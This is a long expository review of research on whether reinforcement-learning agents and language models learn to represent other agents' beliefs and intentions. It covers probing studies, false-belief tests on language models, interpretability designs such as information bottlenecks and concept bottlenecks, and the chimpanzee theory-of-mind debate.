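Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for models of others in agents that had no component built for modeling them. Three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks, and each landmark needs one agent. The reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and it also falls with every collision. Each agent receives 14 numbers, which give its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

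After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more and trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would end up covering. They trained a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps and tested it on held-out episodes. Probes trained on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Probes trained on the second hidden layer or the 14 input numbers were less accurate, and those trained on the agent's actions did no better than chance.

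Since the first layer computes its activations from the input, it can only make information about the other agents easier to read, not add to it. Matiisen and colleagues took this as evidence that the agents model one another's intentions. However, the readout beat chance even at the first time step, when the others had hardly moved. A layer that computes which landmark is closest to each agent could produce this result without representing intentions.

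The first version of the readout had scored much higher because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In the training run that the paper describes in detail, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, those in which each landmark had one agent. A readout that ignored the activations and always answered "landmark 3" would have been right about agent 3 nearly every time. Always answering with the favourite landmark would have scored about 75% for each of the other two agents. The researchers then removed the favourites by shuffling the order of the agents in every training episode, and the readout scored 50% to 70%, less than this guessing would have scored before.

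Because each agent had a favourite landmark, the agents didn't need to watch one another, just as an agent doesn't need to watch a partner who nearly always takes door A. To test this, Matiisen and colleagues put one trained agent with two simple ones that always went straight to their own fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. They called the simple agents "Sheldons", because each has its own spot. The table gives the results for the same training run.

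| Agent | Measure | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of successful episodes with training partners | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | Success when only this landmark is free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| 2 | Share of successful episodes with training partners | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | Success when only this landmark is free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | Share of successful episodes with training partners | 1% | 0% | 99% |
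| 3 | Success when only this landmark is free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The three trained agents together succeeded in 48% of episodes. With new partners, Agent 3 did better than that when its favourite landmark was free, presumably because these partners never missed theirs. When either of the other landmarks was free, it almost always failed, although its input showed where the other two agents were going. Other training runs gave similar results. The agents had co-adapted, meaning each had learned a policy that worked only with its training partners.

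Matiisen and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Shuffling the agents' order meant that an agent could no longer assume that, say, the second set of coordinates belonged to whoever goes to landmark 2. Shuffled agents did about equally well with trained partners and with Sheldons.
- Having all three agents share one network made them much worse with each other, but better than the original agents with Sheldons.
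- Training an ensemble of several networks for each position improved results among trained agents but did not close the gap.

The 50% to 70% readout came from agents trained with shuffling, while the failures in the table came from agents trained without it. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent can represent its partners' intentions yet fail to act on them.

### Partners that vary

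Co-adaptation remains common. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained together can settle on conventions that let them ignore their observations and memory. These conventions broke down with partners that did not adapt. The same networks learned to rely on their observations when the task required it, so the paper attributes the problem to the usual test environments rather than the networks.

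*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests which conditions lead an agent to model its partner. An agent with a memory plays the soup-making game Overcooked with partners that differ in how fast they prepare ingredients and how fast they serve. The agent can tell its partner which job to do. It is rewarded for soups and, early in training, also for intermediate steps, but it is not trained to predict anything about its partner.

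The researchers trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the game went on. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them. Accuracy was lower for agents trained with a single partner, and lowest for agents that had trained with varied partners but could not direct them. Training with varied partners was not enough by itself, as one would expect, because knowing a partner's strengths is less useful to an agent that cannot assign the jobs.

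Part of this difference may arise because an agent that gives orders stores them in its memory. If the agent has chosen well, the orders match the partner's strengths, so a probe could pick up the order instead of an estimate of speed. The behaviour is still good evidence of adaptation. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The agent had learned about skill, which is simpler than a belief or a desire.

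Varied opponents can also change what agents learn in games with conflicting interests. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from the moves.

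These agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers gave them the label or removed the fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that adapts to its opponent during a game is open to extortion, because the opponent can make cooperating the agent's best response and then take more than its share. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In separate experiments, a new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to extort it, and two extorting agents trained together became more cooperative.

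Agents can sometimes work well with unfamiliar partners without modeling them. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that agents that each learned independently from their own reward worked about as well with new teammates as agents trained with a changing set of partners. The result may depend on the game. In *PopGen* (2026), agents trained only with copies of themselves earned nothing with their worst new partners in two games, including Overcooked. Training with more diverse partners raised the worst-case score.

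*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results with unseen partners on two cooperative games, Yokai and a version of Overcooked. Off-the-shelf coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, produced the players. The agents were told to do well with unfamiliar partners but received feedback only from self-play. One way to succeed is to choose a convention that any sensible partner would also choose, which requires some idea of how others reason but no model of the particular partner.

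### Why predicting text might reward tracking beliefs

A language model first learns to predict ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions, but then the ability is no longer a by-product. A test story from *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) shows why predicting ordinary text might favour keeping track of beliefs. David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the text continues "David thinks the wine is in the".

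A human author would probably write "garage". As with ToMnet's predictions, the loss is lower when the model gives more probability to what actually comes next. Gradient descent therefore favours any computation that raises that probability, including keeping track of what David saw. But the pressure to learn this is weak, because most words in most texts do not depend on anyone's false belief, and simpler clues, such as the wording of the sentence, may often be enough.

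In 2018, Aru and Vicente doubted that this route could work. They wrote that, on some views of communication, mindreading has to come before language, so training on huge collections of text would never produce agents that could communicate meaningfully. They also expected that scaling up existing methods would not produce human-level mindreading. Language models have since become capable conversational partners, but it is still unclear how much of human belief reasoning can be learned from text.

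### How far word statistics explain the answers

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 language models whose weights anyone can download. They used twelve stories like the one about the wine, in 16 versions each. In half of the 192 passages David is away when Marta moves the wine, and in the other half he watches her do it, so that he knows it is in the fridge. The last sentence says either where David "thinks" the wine is or where he goes to get it. The order in which the passage mentions the two places also varies, so a model cannot succeed by always naming the first or the last. For each passage, the researchers calculated

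log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

The log odds should be positive if David was away and negative if he watched. They differed reliably between the two cases in 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. The best models answered 74.5% of the passages correctly and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Models with ten times as many parameters (the weights and other learned numbers) scored about 8 percentage points higher.

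Trott and colleagues then tested whether word statistics could account for the human answers. If people were responding only to the patterns that a language model picks up, knowing whether David saw the move should not improve predictions of their answers beyond what the model's log odds provide. It improved the predictions for all 41 models. Learning from text was therefore enough to make some models sensitive to what a character knows, but none of them accounted for the full human effect.

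The result was different for the word "thinks". People were more likely to answer "garage" after "David thinks" than after a sentence about where he goes, even when he had seen the wine being moved. Most of the models showed the same bias, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of their range. A plausible reason is that writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, and "knows" when it is true. A model can learn this pattern of word use from text without working out what David saw.

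These results do not set a limit on what text can teach, because the models tested came from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, which were well behind the strongest systems by late 2026. Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models because outsiders do not know what went into them, but expected that those models might do better.

### When the ability appears in training

OLMo 2 is useful for studying how the ability develops, because its makers published its training data and copies of the model saved during training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) confirmed that the 192 false-belief passages were not in the training data. It found that OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its pretraining tokens, but needed 12.5% to beat chance on the passages.

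At the end of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter version answered 94% of the "thinks" passages correctly when the character's belief was false, but only 19% when it was true. A model that always named the original location after "thinks" would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones, so a high score on false beliefs alone can come almost entirely from a response to that word. The 32-billion-parameter version gives better evidence of tracking beliefs. On passages about where the character goes, which avoid the word "thinks", it scored 83% on false beliefs and 75% on true ones, and a fixed preference for one location could not produce both scores.

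Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the activations of a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. They took the average difference between its activations on passages containing "thinks" and on matching passages without the word, then added that difference while the model processed passages without it. Accuracy rose when the character's belief was false and fell when it was true, which is what we would expect if the word itself were shifting the answers.

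Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models trained on less than a tenth as much text. All the Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance, and so did the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, so size and quantity of text were both necessary. They improved only towards the end of the main stage of pretraining, after processing trillions of tokens, which is orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime.

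Late in the main stage of training, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly became more accurate on false-belief passages without "thinks" and, at about the same time, less accurate on true-belief passages with it. A general shift towards naming the original location would cause both changes. Subsequent training, including on examples of good answers and on human preferences, further improved the model's accuracy on false-belief passages without "thinks" but did not remove the effect of the word.

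Rivière and colleagues also checked whether the model could follow the facts of the stories. It learned to report the object's first and last locations before it learned to answer the belief questions, and its answers about location were generally more accurate. This order makes sense if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events. But the model also made mistakes that are hard to explain if it had a coherent picture of the scene. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge, yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the" the model favoured the garage. It was also more inclined to name the garage for Marta when David had a false belief. When asked who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the character who moved it later.

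## Why the learned variables are hard to read, and designs that expose them

OLMo 2's mistakes about Marta would be easier to explain if researchers could look up what the model had stored about her belief. In a hand-built Bayesian program, they could print a variable named "belief". They can also print every activation in a trained network, but the activations have no names, and perhaps none of them represents a belief.

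### The argument for opacity

The argument that black-box training leaves a network opaque has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss constrains only the network's outputs on the training cases.
2. Many different internal computations give the same outputs on those cases.
3. Nothing in training ties an internal variable to a concept such as belief.
4. Correct outputs therefore do not reveal which variables the network contains.

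The claim about the loss is true by definition, but the architecture and training data also constrain what a network learns. A ToMnet that summarises each agent in two numbers cannot store a full record of the agent's past, whatever the loss. Varied training cases rule out more ways of predicting than narrow ones do. A designer can also depart from black-box training by adding a term to the loss that scores the activations.

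Two networks can store different variables and still give the same outputs. Suppose one network stores a person's belief as x and their desire as y, and its next layer uses both. A second network stores u = x + y and v = x − y, and its next layer first recovers x as (u + v)/2 and y as (u − v)/2. The two networks give the same output for every input, even though u and v each mix belief with desire. Infinitely many other mixtures would also work.

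This mixing is fairly harmless, because a linear probe trained on u and v could still recover x. Other differences matter more. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that a network may have several separate mechanisms where one would do, each entangled with mechanisms for other things. Such an observer network might use one mechanism when a blue object is moved out of sight and another when a red object is. It would then have no single variable for where the agent believes things are.

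Naming the parts of a network after concepts does not tie their variables to those concepts. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) divide their model of a person into modules for belief, desire and action. They note that if all three were neural networks trained end to end, nothing would ensure that the desire module's output represented an intent.

Training tends to favour simple solutions, but these may not involve representing beliefs and desires. Representing them may be the simplest way to predict an agent across thousands of mazes, and ToMnet grouped simple agents by their preferred object even when it had to predict only their next move. In the two-agent competition for food, however, a rule about the dominant agent's position and orientation would be simpler than any representation of what it sees, so training would tend to favour the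 rule. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a rule would be enough. It also observes that most work on theory of mind in deep learning had not examined the trained weights or activations, so it was unclear what the networks had learned.

### When theory says what to look for

The argument for opacity is weakest when the best possible prediction can be derived mathematically. For ToMnet's random agents, this prediction depends only on how often the agent has taken each action. Histories with different counts usually require different predictions, so a network that predicts optimally must be in a different internal state after each. We can therefore infer from its outputs that its internal state contains the information in the counts.

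A network's predictions do not reveal the format in which it stores information. "Left, left, up" and "up, left, left" have the same count of each direction and should lead to the same prediction, but a network may store them differently.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) looked inside networks trained on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks of this type, each with a known best solution. One task closely resembles predicting ToMnet's random agents, but with three possible outcomes instead of five actions.

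They asked whether the network and the ideal Bayesian calculation could simulate each other. To test this, they trained a small translator network to turn the internal states of one into those of the other, and then made two checks:

- The translated state should be close to the state that the other system is actually in after the same inputs.
- The translated state should lead to the same predictions or equally good choices.

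The trained networks approximately passed the checks in both directions. However, the states often matched about as well before training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an untrained network with a memory already retains enough of its inputs for the translator to work. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network learned to keep the counts through training.

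Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the same test to a wider range of tasks. These beliefs are the agent's own beliefs about hidden facts, such as which door has a tiger behind it. Agents trained only on reward could reach the best policy without learning a representation equivalent to the compact Bayesian belief. Kuo and colleagues interpret the earlier gambling results the same way, probably because several network states corresponded to one Bayesian state. This is direct evidence for the second premise, since the agents behaved optimally even though their internal variables differed from the Bayesian ones.

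They then changed the training objective. One network compresses the agent's history into a small set of numbers and learns to predict the next observation and reward from them. A separate network chooses actions using only those numbers, and the first network is not trained to maximize reward. The compressed numbers came closer to the Bayesian beliefs than the internal variables of agents trained on reward alone.

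On one task the change also improved behaviour. Nine slot machines pay 1 each, a tenth pays 5, and an eleventh pays little but its payout identifies the one that pays 5 (0.3 means machine 3). Only the agents that learned to predict found the best strategy, which is to play the eleventh machine first.

In most interesting cases, nobody has a formula for the best prediction of what a person will do next, so researchers cannot work out in advance what a network must keep track of.

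### ToMnet's embeddings and the information bottleneck

From ToMnet's two-number embeddings, an analyst could see which action a random agent favoured or which object a goal-seeking agent preferred. When Rabinowitz and colleagues moved on to agents that were themselves trained networks, two numbers gave poor results. Eight were enough for good predictions, but the researchers found it difficult to discern any structure in them. They suggested that this was because the prediction net was fairly deep, so it could presumably decode almost any arrangement of the information, and because nothing in the loss favoured compressing the embedding or separating its contents.

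They therefore added an information bottleneck, which charges the network for the information that it stores. The character net no longer outputs eight fixed numbers. For each dimension it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve, and ToMnet draws the embedding at random from the resulting distribution, q. The loss gains a penalty for every departure of q from a standard distribution, p, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension:

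penalty = β × KL(q‖p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a single dimension it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the loss, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the agent. A dimension that places an agent precisely, say at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, has a divergence of 3.8, which adds 0.038 to the loss at β = 0.01. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 during training, so ToMnet could learn to predict before it had to limit the information in the embedding. Adding the character embedding had reduced the loss by 0.16 for predicting which object an agent would pick up, so training favours keeping information about preferences and dropping information that does not improve the predictions.

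By contrast, two dimensions separated the three species of agent (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory), and another two separated agents by preferred object. The other four went unused, and every agent's distribution in them collapsed to the standard one. Blind agents also stayed at the standard distribution in the two preference dimensions, because their behaviour does not show which object they prefer.

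The embedding also separated sighted agents without memory into two clusters, a division the researchers had not known about. When they compared ToMnet's predictions for the centre of each cluster, they found that one type of agent explored mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The agents had learned the two classic ways of getting through a maze without memory, which are to follow the wall on the left or the wall on the right.

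The bottleneck needs no labels, but someone still has to work out what each dimension represents. Rabinowitz and colleagues could identify the species and preference dimensions because they already knew both traits for each agent and could colour the points accordingly. The dimensions also mix traits, since the two wall-following clusters appeared in the same two dimensions that separated the species. All the structure they describe concerns lasting traits. They also applied the penalty to the mental-state embedding, where one would look for a belief that changes during an episode, but they report no legible structure there.

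### Training a network to report beliefs

If compression does not make beliefs readable, a designer can train the network to predict them explicitly. Rabinowitz and colleagues first trained the maze agents to output their beliefs about where each object was. At every step, an extra output gave 122 probabilities per object, one for each of the 121 squares and one for the object being gone. ToMnet then learned to predict these probabilities from an agent's behaviour, with a loss that compared its predictions with the agent's output.

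The predicted reports mostly made sense. ToMnet predicted that an agent's reported belief would change if the agent saw the objects swap places, but not if the swap happened out of its view. It also predicted that agents with narrower views would report more false beliefs. As in its predictions of behaviour, ToMnet blurred the boundary between what an agent could and could not see.

However, each agent computed its reports and its actions from the same memory through separate outputs, so the reports did not cause the actions. An agent could in principle report that the blue object was on the left and go right for an unrelated reason. ToMnet likewise predicts actions and beliefs through separate branches of one network, so editing the predicted belief would not change the predicted action.

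Rabinowitz and colleagues did not expect this method to scale in its current form. It needs belief labels, which are hard to get outside a simulation, and a separate output for every fact an agent might have a belief about. Five objects in an 11×11 maze already take 610 numbers. They suggested that a future system might learn a general summary of an agent's beliefs that it could query as needed.

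### Giving internal variables names

A concept bottleneck puts the named variables in the path of the prediction. In the standard form, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets it out, one network g predicts a set of labelled concepts from the input x, and a second network f makes the final prediction ŷ from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

An analyst can read ĉ, change one of its entries and run f again.

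Oguntola and colleagues used a related method called concept whitening to predict the intentions of human players. Their data came from 75 runs of a search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft, in which a player has ten minutes to treat 34 victims in a damaged building. Critically injured victims are worth more points but take longer to treat and die sooner. Some players did not know about this trade-off, and some did not know that a beep meant a victim was nearby.

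Only the desire module is a neural network. A hand-written rule tracks what the player has seen, and A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, turns an intended destination into actions. Nobody had recorded what players intended at each moment, so the researchers had to generate these labels. They sampled possible destinations, used A* to compute the action each would lead to, and trained another network to infer the destination from the action. They then combined this network's output with where the real players went next to estimate what the players intended.

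Concept whitening transforms one layer of the desire module. It first removes the correlations between the layer's activations and puts them on the same scale, then rotates them so that examples of each concept, such as "critical victim in view", strongly activate that concept's axis. Oguntola and colleagues tried three sets of concepts, training the network either from scratch or from the weights of the ordinary network. They tested it on a held-out fifth of the runs.

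| Concepts with their own axis | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 73.0% | not applicable |
| What is in view | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| What is in view, time elapsed | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| What is in view, time elapsed, what the player had been told | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Labelled axes improved accuracy by 11 points with the full set, but reduced it by 32 points with the smallest set when training started from scratch. The labels that affected accuracy recorded what each player had been told, which the experimenters knew because they had arranged it. An observer in ordinary life would rarely have such labels.

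A simple decision tree could use the labelled axes to determine, with 93% accuracy, whether the network would predict a critical victim, another victim or an opening. The axes therefore contain information about the prediction, but this doesn't show that the network relies on them. The network also has connections that bypass the whitened layer, so the prediction can use information from earlier layers that never passes through the labelled axes.

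*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) presents a later design that addresses this problem in agents that act. Each agent has a belief layer trained on the true state of the game, and an unlabelled "residual" for anything else it needs to choose well. Because the agent might otherwise put everything into the residual and ignore the belief layer, the loss penalises the mutual information between the two. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, and is zero only if they are independent. The reward also does not affect the training of the belief layer, so the agent cannot repurpose the layer to earn more reward.

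In the test game, two agents know roughly how close they are to a target landmark, and an adversary has to work out from their movements which landmark it is. Adding the belief layer raised the two agents' average reward from 1.89 to 2.21, and also rewarding them for predicting the beliefs of others raised it to 2.76. These results are preliminary and come from one simple game, and the training requires the right answer for every belief. The researchers compared only rewards and did not edit an agent's beliefs to see whether its actions changed to match.

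### Whether a labelled variable means only its label

A labelled variable can match its label and still carry other information. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a pedestrian believes the library is open. It outputs 0.93 for people who are heading to the gym and 0.91 for people who are heading to a café. Both values correctly indicate "open", but a second network trained on them could learn to tell 0.93 from 0.91 and so predict the destination. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

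I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, Y is the answer to the task, C is the true concept and Ĉ is the network's version of it. Leakage occurs if the network's version contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. As *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes, leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect the model's performance.

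One test for leakage is to train the network on wrong concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with image classifiers, giving each training image the concept labels of a different image. A classifier that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten classes. One design that makes its final decision from continuous concept values leaked strongly, while another showed no sign of leakage, so leakage depends on the design. Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.93 and 0.91, but would also throw away real uncertainty about what someone believes.

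In the pedestrian model by Doering and colleagues, earlier trips affect the predicted destination only through estimated desires and beliefs, both represented as continuous probabilities. The loss for the destination also helps train the belief estimates. Their F1 score on false beliefs peaked at 40% early in training and then fell to 33%. The researchers think the estimates lost some accuracy because they were adapting to the destination prediction. Leakage could easily arise in this situation, although these results do not prove that it did.

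Doering and colleagues also tested how the restriction affects accuracy. They trained a second network on the same labels but let it predict the destination directly from its unlabelled summaries of earlier trips. When both networks were given the complete route and tested on new patterns of false belief, the restricted network was right 52% of the time and the unrestricted one 44%. In a separate check with five random starts, the unrestricted network did better, at 25% against 20%. When the simulator made false beliefs more common, both scored about 30%. Across these tests, the restriction had no consistent effect on accuracy.

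When false beliefs were more frequent, the network also estimated beliefs more accurately, with F1 on test cases rising from 39% to 52%. Its difficulty with beliefs was therefore partly due to a shortage of examples.

In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether editing a belief or desire changed the network's prediction correctly. Halfway along a route, they edited one of these variables and recorded the destination the network then rated most likely. They then gave the simulated pedestrian the same belief or desire and ran the simulator to see where it went. The two destinations matched in 6% to 9% of cases for beliefs and 9% to 22% for desires. A random choice among the 24 destinations would match about 4% of the time. The simulator's choice of destination is partly random, so even a perfect model would often miss. Still, the results show that a variable can be easy to edit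 without being very useful for predicting what a person with that belief or desire would do.

### Networks inside a Bayesian calculation

Hybrid systems avoid some of these problems by keeping the named variables in a program and using a neural network to supply the numbers that are hard to write by hand. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person whose target it cannot see. For each possible target, a language model generates plausible actions, compares them with what the person did, and supplies the probability of the observed action under that target. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each target. If two targets start out equally likely and the latest move has a probability of 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other, the first target's probability rises to 75%.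 These probabilities affect what the robot does because its planner and conversation module both receive them.

Other systems divide the work in similar ways. The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes BIP-ALM, which uses a language model to extract clues about a person's goal and then scores each candidate goal by Bayesian inverse planning. *Who Knows What* (2026) lists LIMP, a 2025 system that uses inverse planning expressed in language to reason about beliefs, goals and social interactions.

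These designs need no labels for mental states, but someone has to list the possible goals or find a way to generate them, and the system has to evaluate each one. Leakage is less of a concern if the planner simply treats the numbers as probabilities, because no second network can then learn to extract hidden information from them. The language model is now the part that is hard to interpret. We can see that it rated a move at 0.6 under one possible goal, but not whether it considered the person's goal or relied on some other regularity.

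A fully explicit program has no such gap. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a programming language called memo, in which one line can record that Zoe met Ali at a bar and update her belief about where he works. Another line retrieves the probability she assigns to his working at City Hall. But a person has to write a model of each situation.

Explicit inference is also slow, according to *MindZero* (2026), because the number of possible mental states may be infinite and evaluating each one means planning what a person in that state would do. *MindZero* instead trains a language model that also handles images to output likely mental states and their probabilities directly. *Who Knows What* describes a method of this type that needs no labelled mental states, because a planner rewards the model for proposing states that would make the observed actions likely.

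This changes the argument for opacity, because training ties the model's output to a concept if the planner interprets "she believes the cup is in the kitchen" according to fixed definitions. The output can still be wrong, since different combinations of belief and desire may explain the same actions equally well. The loss also still constrains only the network's output, not the calculation that produces it.

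## Shortcuts, overfitting and real models of minds

An observer network that correctly predicts where an agent will look for a blue object may have learned any of four things, and each requires a different test.

The network may have memorised its training cases, in effect storing which way each agent went in each maze. The standard check is to test it on new mazes of the same kind, where a network that has only memorised can do no better than guess.

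The network may have learned a shortcut, a rule that is simpler than the intended one but still succeeds on the given task. For example, the rule "the agent goes back to where the blue object was, unless the object moved within two squares of it" might give the right answer in every maze that the designers' software can generate. The test has to include cases where the rule and the agent's belief lead to different predictions, because new mazes of the same kind will not reveal the shortcut.

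The network may have a real but narrow model of mental states, such as a variable that tracks where the agent thinks the blue object is, but only in mazes like these. Passing the cases where the shortcut rule and the agent's belief lead to different predictions is evidence for such a model, but it rules out only the shortcuts that researchers thought of. A researcher therefore also has to find the variable, change it and see whether the network's prediction changes to match.

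Finally, the network may have a general model of mental states, in which it uses the same variable to represent an agent's belief however the agent formed it and whatever the question is. The agent might have read a map or listened to a liar, and the network might have to predict what the agent will say instead of where it will go. Changing the task in these ways distinguishes a general model from a narrow one.

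Statisticians usually use "overfitting" to mean memorising training examples. A shortcut is task-specific overfitting, because the network has learned regularities of the training task that do not carry over to other tasks that need the same ability. Failure on a new task does not prove that a network was using a shortcut, since a narrow model of mental states would fail there too. A network may also track beliefs in some cases and use a shortcut in others.

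### The same argument about chimpanzees

Animal psychologists have argued over this problem for decades. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes one of the food competitions that Aru and Vicente drew on. The subordinate chimpanzee went for the food more often when the dominant one had not watched the experimenter hide it. The natural conclusion is that the subordinate knew what its rival had seen.

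Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that saying chimpanzees understand mental states adds nothing to the explanation of their behaviour. They assume that chimpanzees sort behaviour into categories and learn what tends to follow, for example that bristling hair and pursed lips come before a charge. A chimpanzee that infers "he has seen the food" must do so from something visible, such as the rival being present and facing it. But a chimpanzee that knew only "a rival who was present and facing the food will go for it" would act the same way. The mentalistic explanation needs both this rule and an inference to a mental state, so it is less economical.

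In their view, more controls do not help. Hare and colleagues also ran a version in which one dominant watched the food being hidden and a different one then came through the door. Subordinates were more willing to approach, which fits the idea that they knew the newcomer was ignorant. It also fits the rule, because the newcomer had not been present and facing the food. Any control of this type changes something visible that the rule can refer to.

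Povinelli and Vonk suggested why people find mindreading such a compelling explanation of chimpanzee behaviour. Humans and chimpanzees may both have inherited the ability to categorise behaviour, and humans alone may then have evolved a second system that reinterprets the same behaviour in terms of minds. If so, people would see mindreading in chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees were capable of it.

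Tomasello, Call and Hare took the opposite view in *Chimpanzees understand psychological states*, published in the same issue of the journal. They held that chimpanzees understand some things about what others see and have just seen, especially when competing, but do not have a human-like theory of mind. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) conceded that a behavioural rule can explain almost any single experiment. But by then they could list ten kinds of study on goals and sixteen on perception and knowledge, many of which put chimpanzees in highly novel situations. In one, a chimpanzee could reach food through a noisy door or a silent one while a human competitor had her head lowered and could not see it. Chimpanzees preferred the silent door from the first trials. A rule about which way rivals are facing cannot explain that preference, so a sceptic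 would have to propose a different rule.

Call and Tomasello objected that nobody had direct evidence for these extra rules or for the experiences that would have taught them. Researchers had also modelled many of the studies on experiments with infants, so a consistent sceptic would have to deny that young children understand goals or perception. However, they said there was still no evidence that chimpanzees understood false beliefs.

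The number of situations matters because a single internal variable can replace many separate rules. Suppose that a rival can find out about food in four ways, and that a chimpanzee might respond to an informed rival in five ways. Separate rules would need 4 × 5 = 20 links. If the four ways all feed one internal variable and the five responses all draw on it, 4 + 5 = 9 links are enough. Povinelli and Vonk accepted that some possible data could favour a variable for mental states because it was more economical. They denied that the chimpanzee data did, because a variable for a category of behaviour would work as well.

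### The goggles test

Povinelli and Vonk adapted a different kind of experiment from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets. She is in total darkness with the red one over her head, but she can still see with the blue one on. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg for food from either. If she chooses the person in the blue bucket, she has apparently used her own experience of seeing to work out what someone else can see. The colours must be arbitrary, and she must never have watched anyone else behave with the buckets on, so that she cannot have learned a rule about people in red buckets. The method is known as the goggles test because Heyes's original version used mirrored goggles.

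The results are mixed. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reports that a test with buckets found no such ability in chimpanzees, but that 18-month-old infants passed a version with blindfolds. The infants were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze if they had worn a trick blindfold they could see through.

Karg and colleagues tried two versions with chimpanzees. In the first, 25 animals looked at toys through a mask that was either opaque or made of fine screen, and then watched an experimenter hold up a similar mask and turn towards a target. They looked at the target in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In the second version, 18 animals could steal food from boxes on either side of a human competitor. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a screen lid that looked opaque to the chimpanzee once closed, though the competitor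 could see through it. This time the chimpanzees used what they had learned about the lids and preferred the box in which the competitor could not see their hand.

Cosmos' *Great apes may be smarter than we've given them credit for* describes a later study by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, who added a barrier of this kind to a false-belief test for three species of ape. An actor saw where an object was, then went behind the barrier while the object was moved. Only apes that had learned first-hand that the barrier was opaque looked towards the old location in anticipation of the actor's search.

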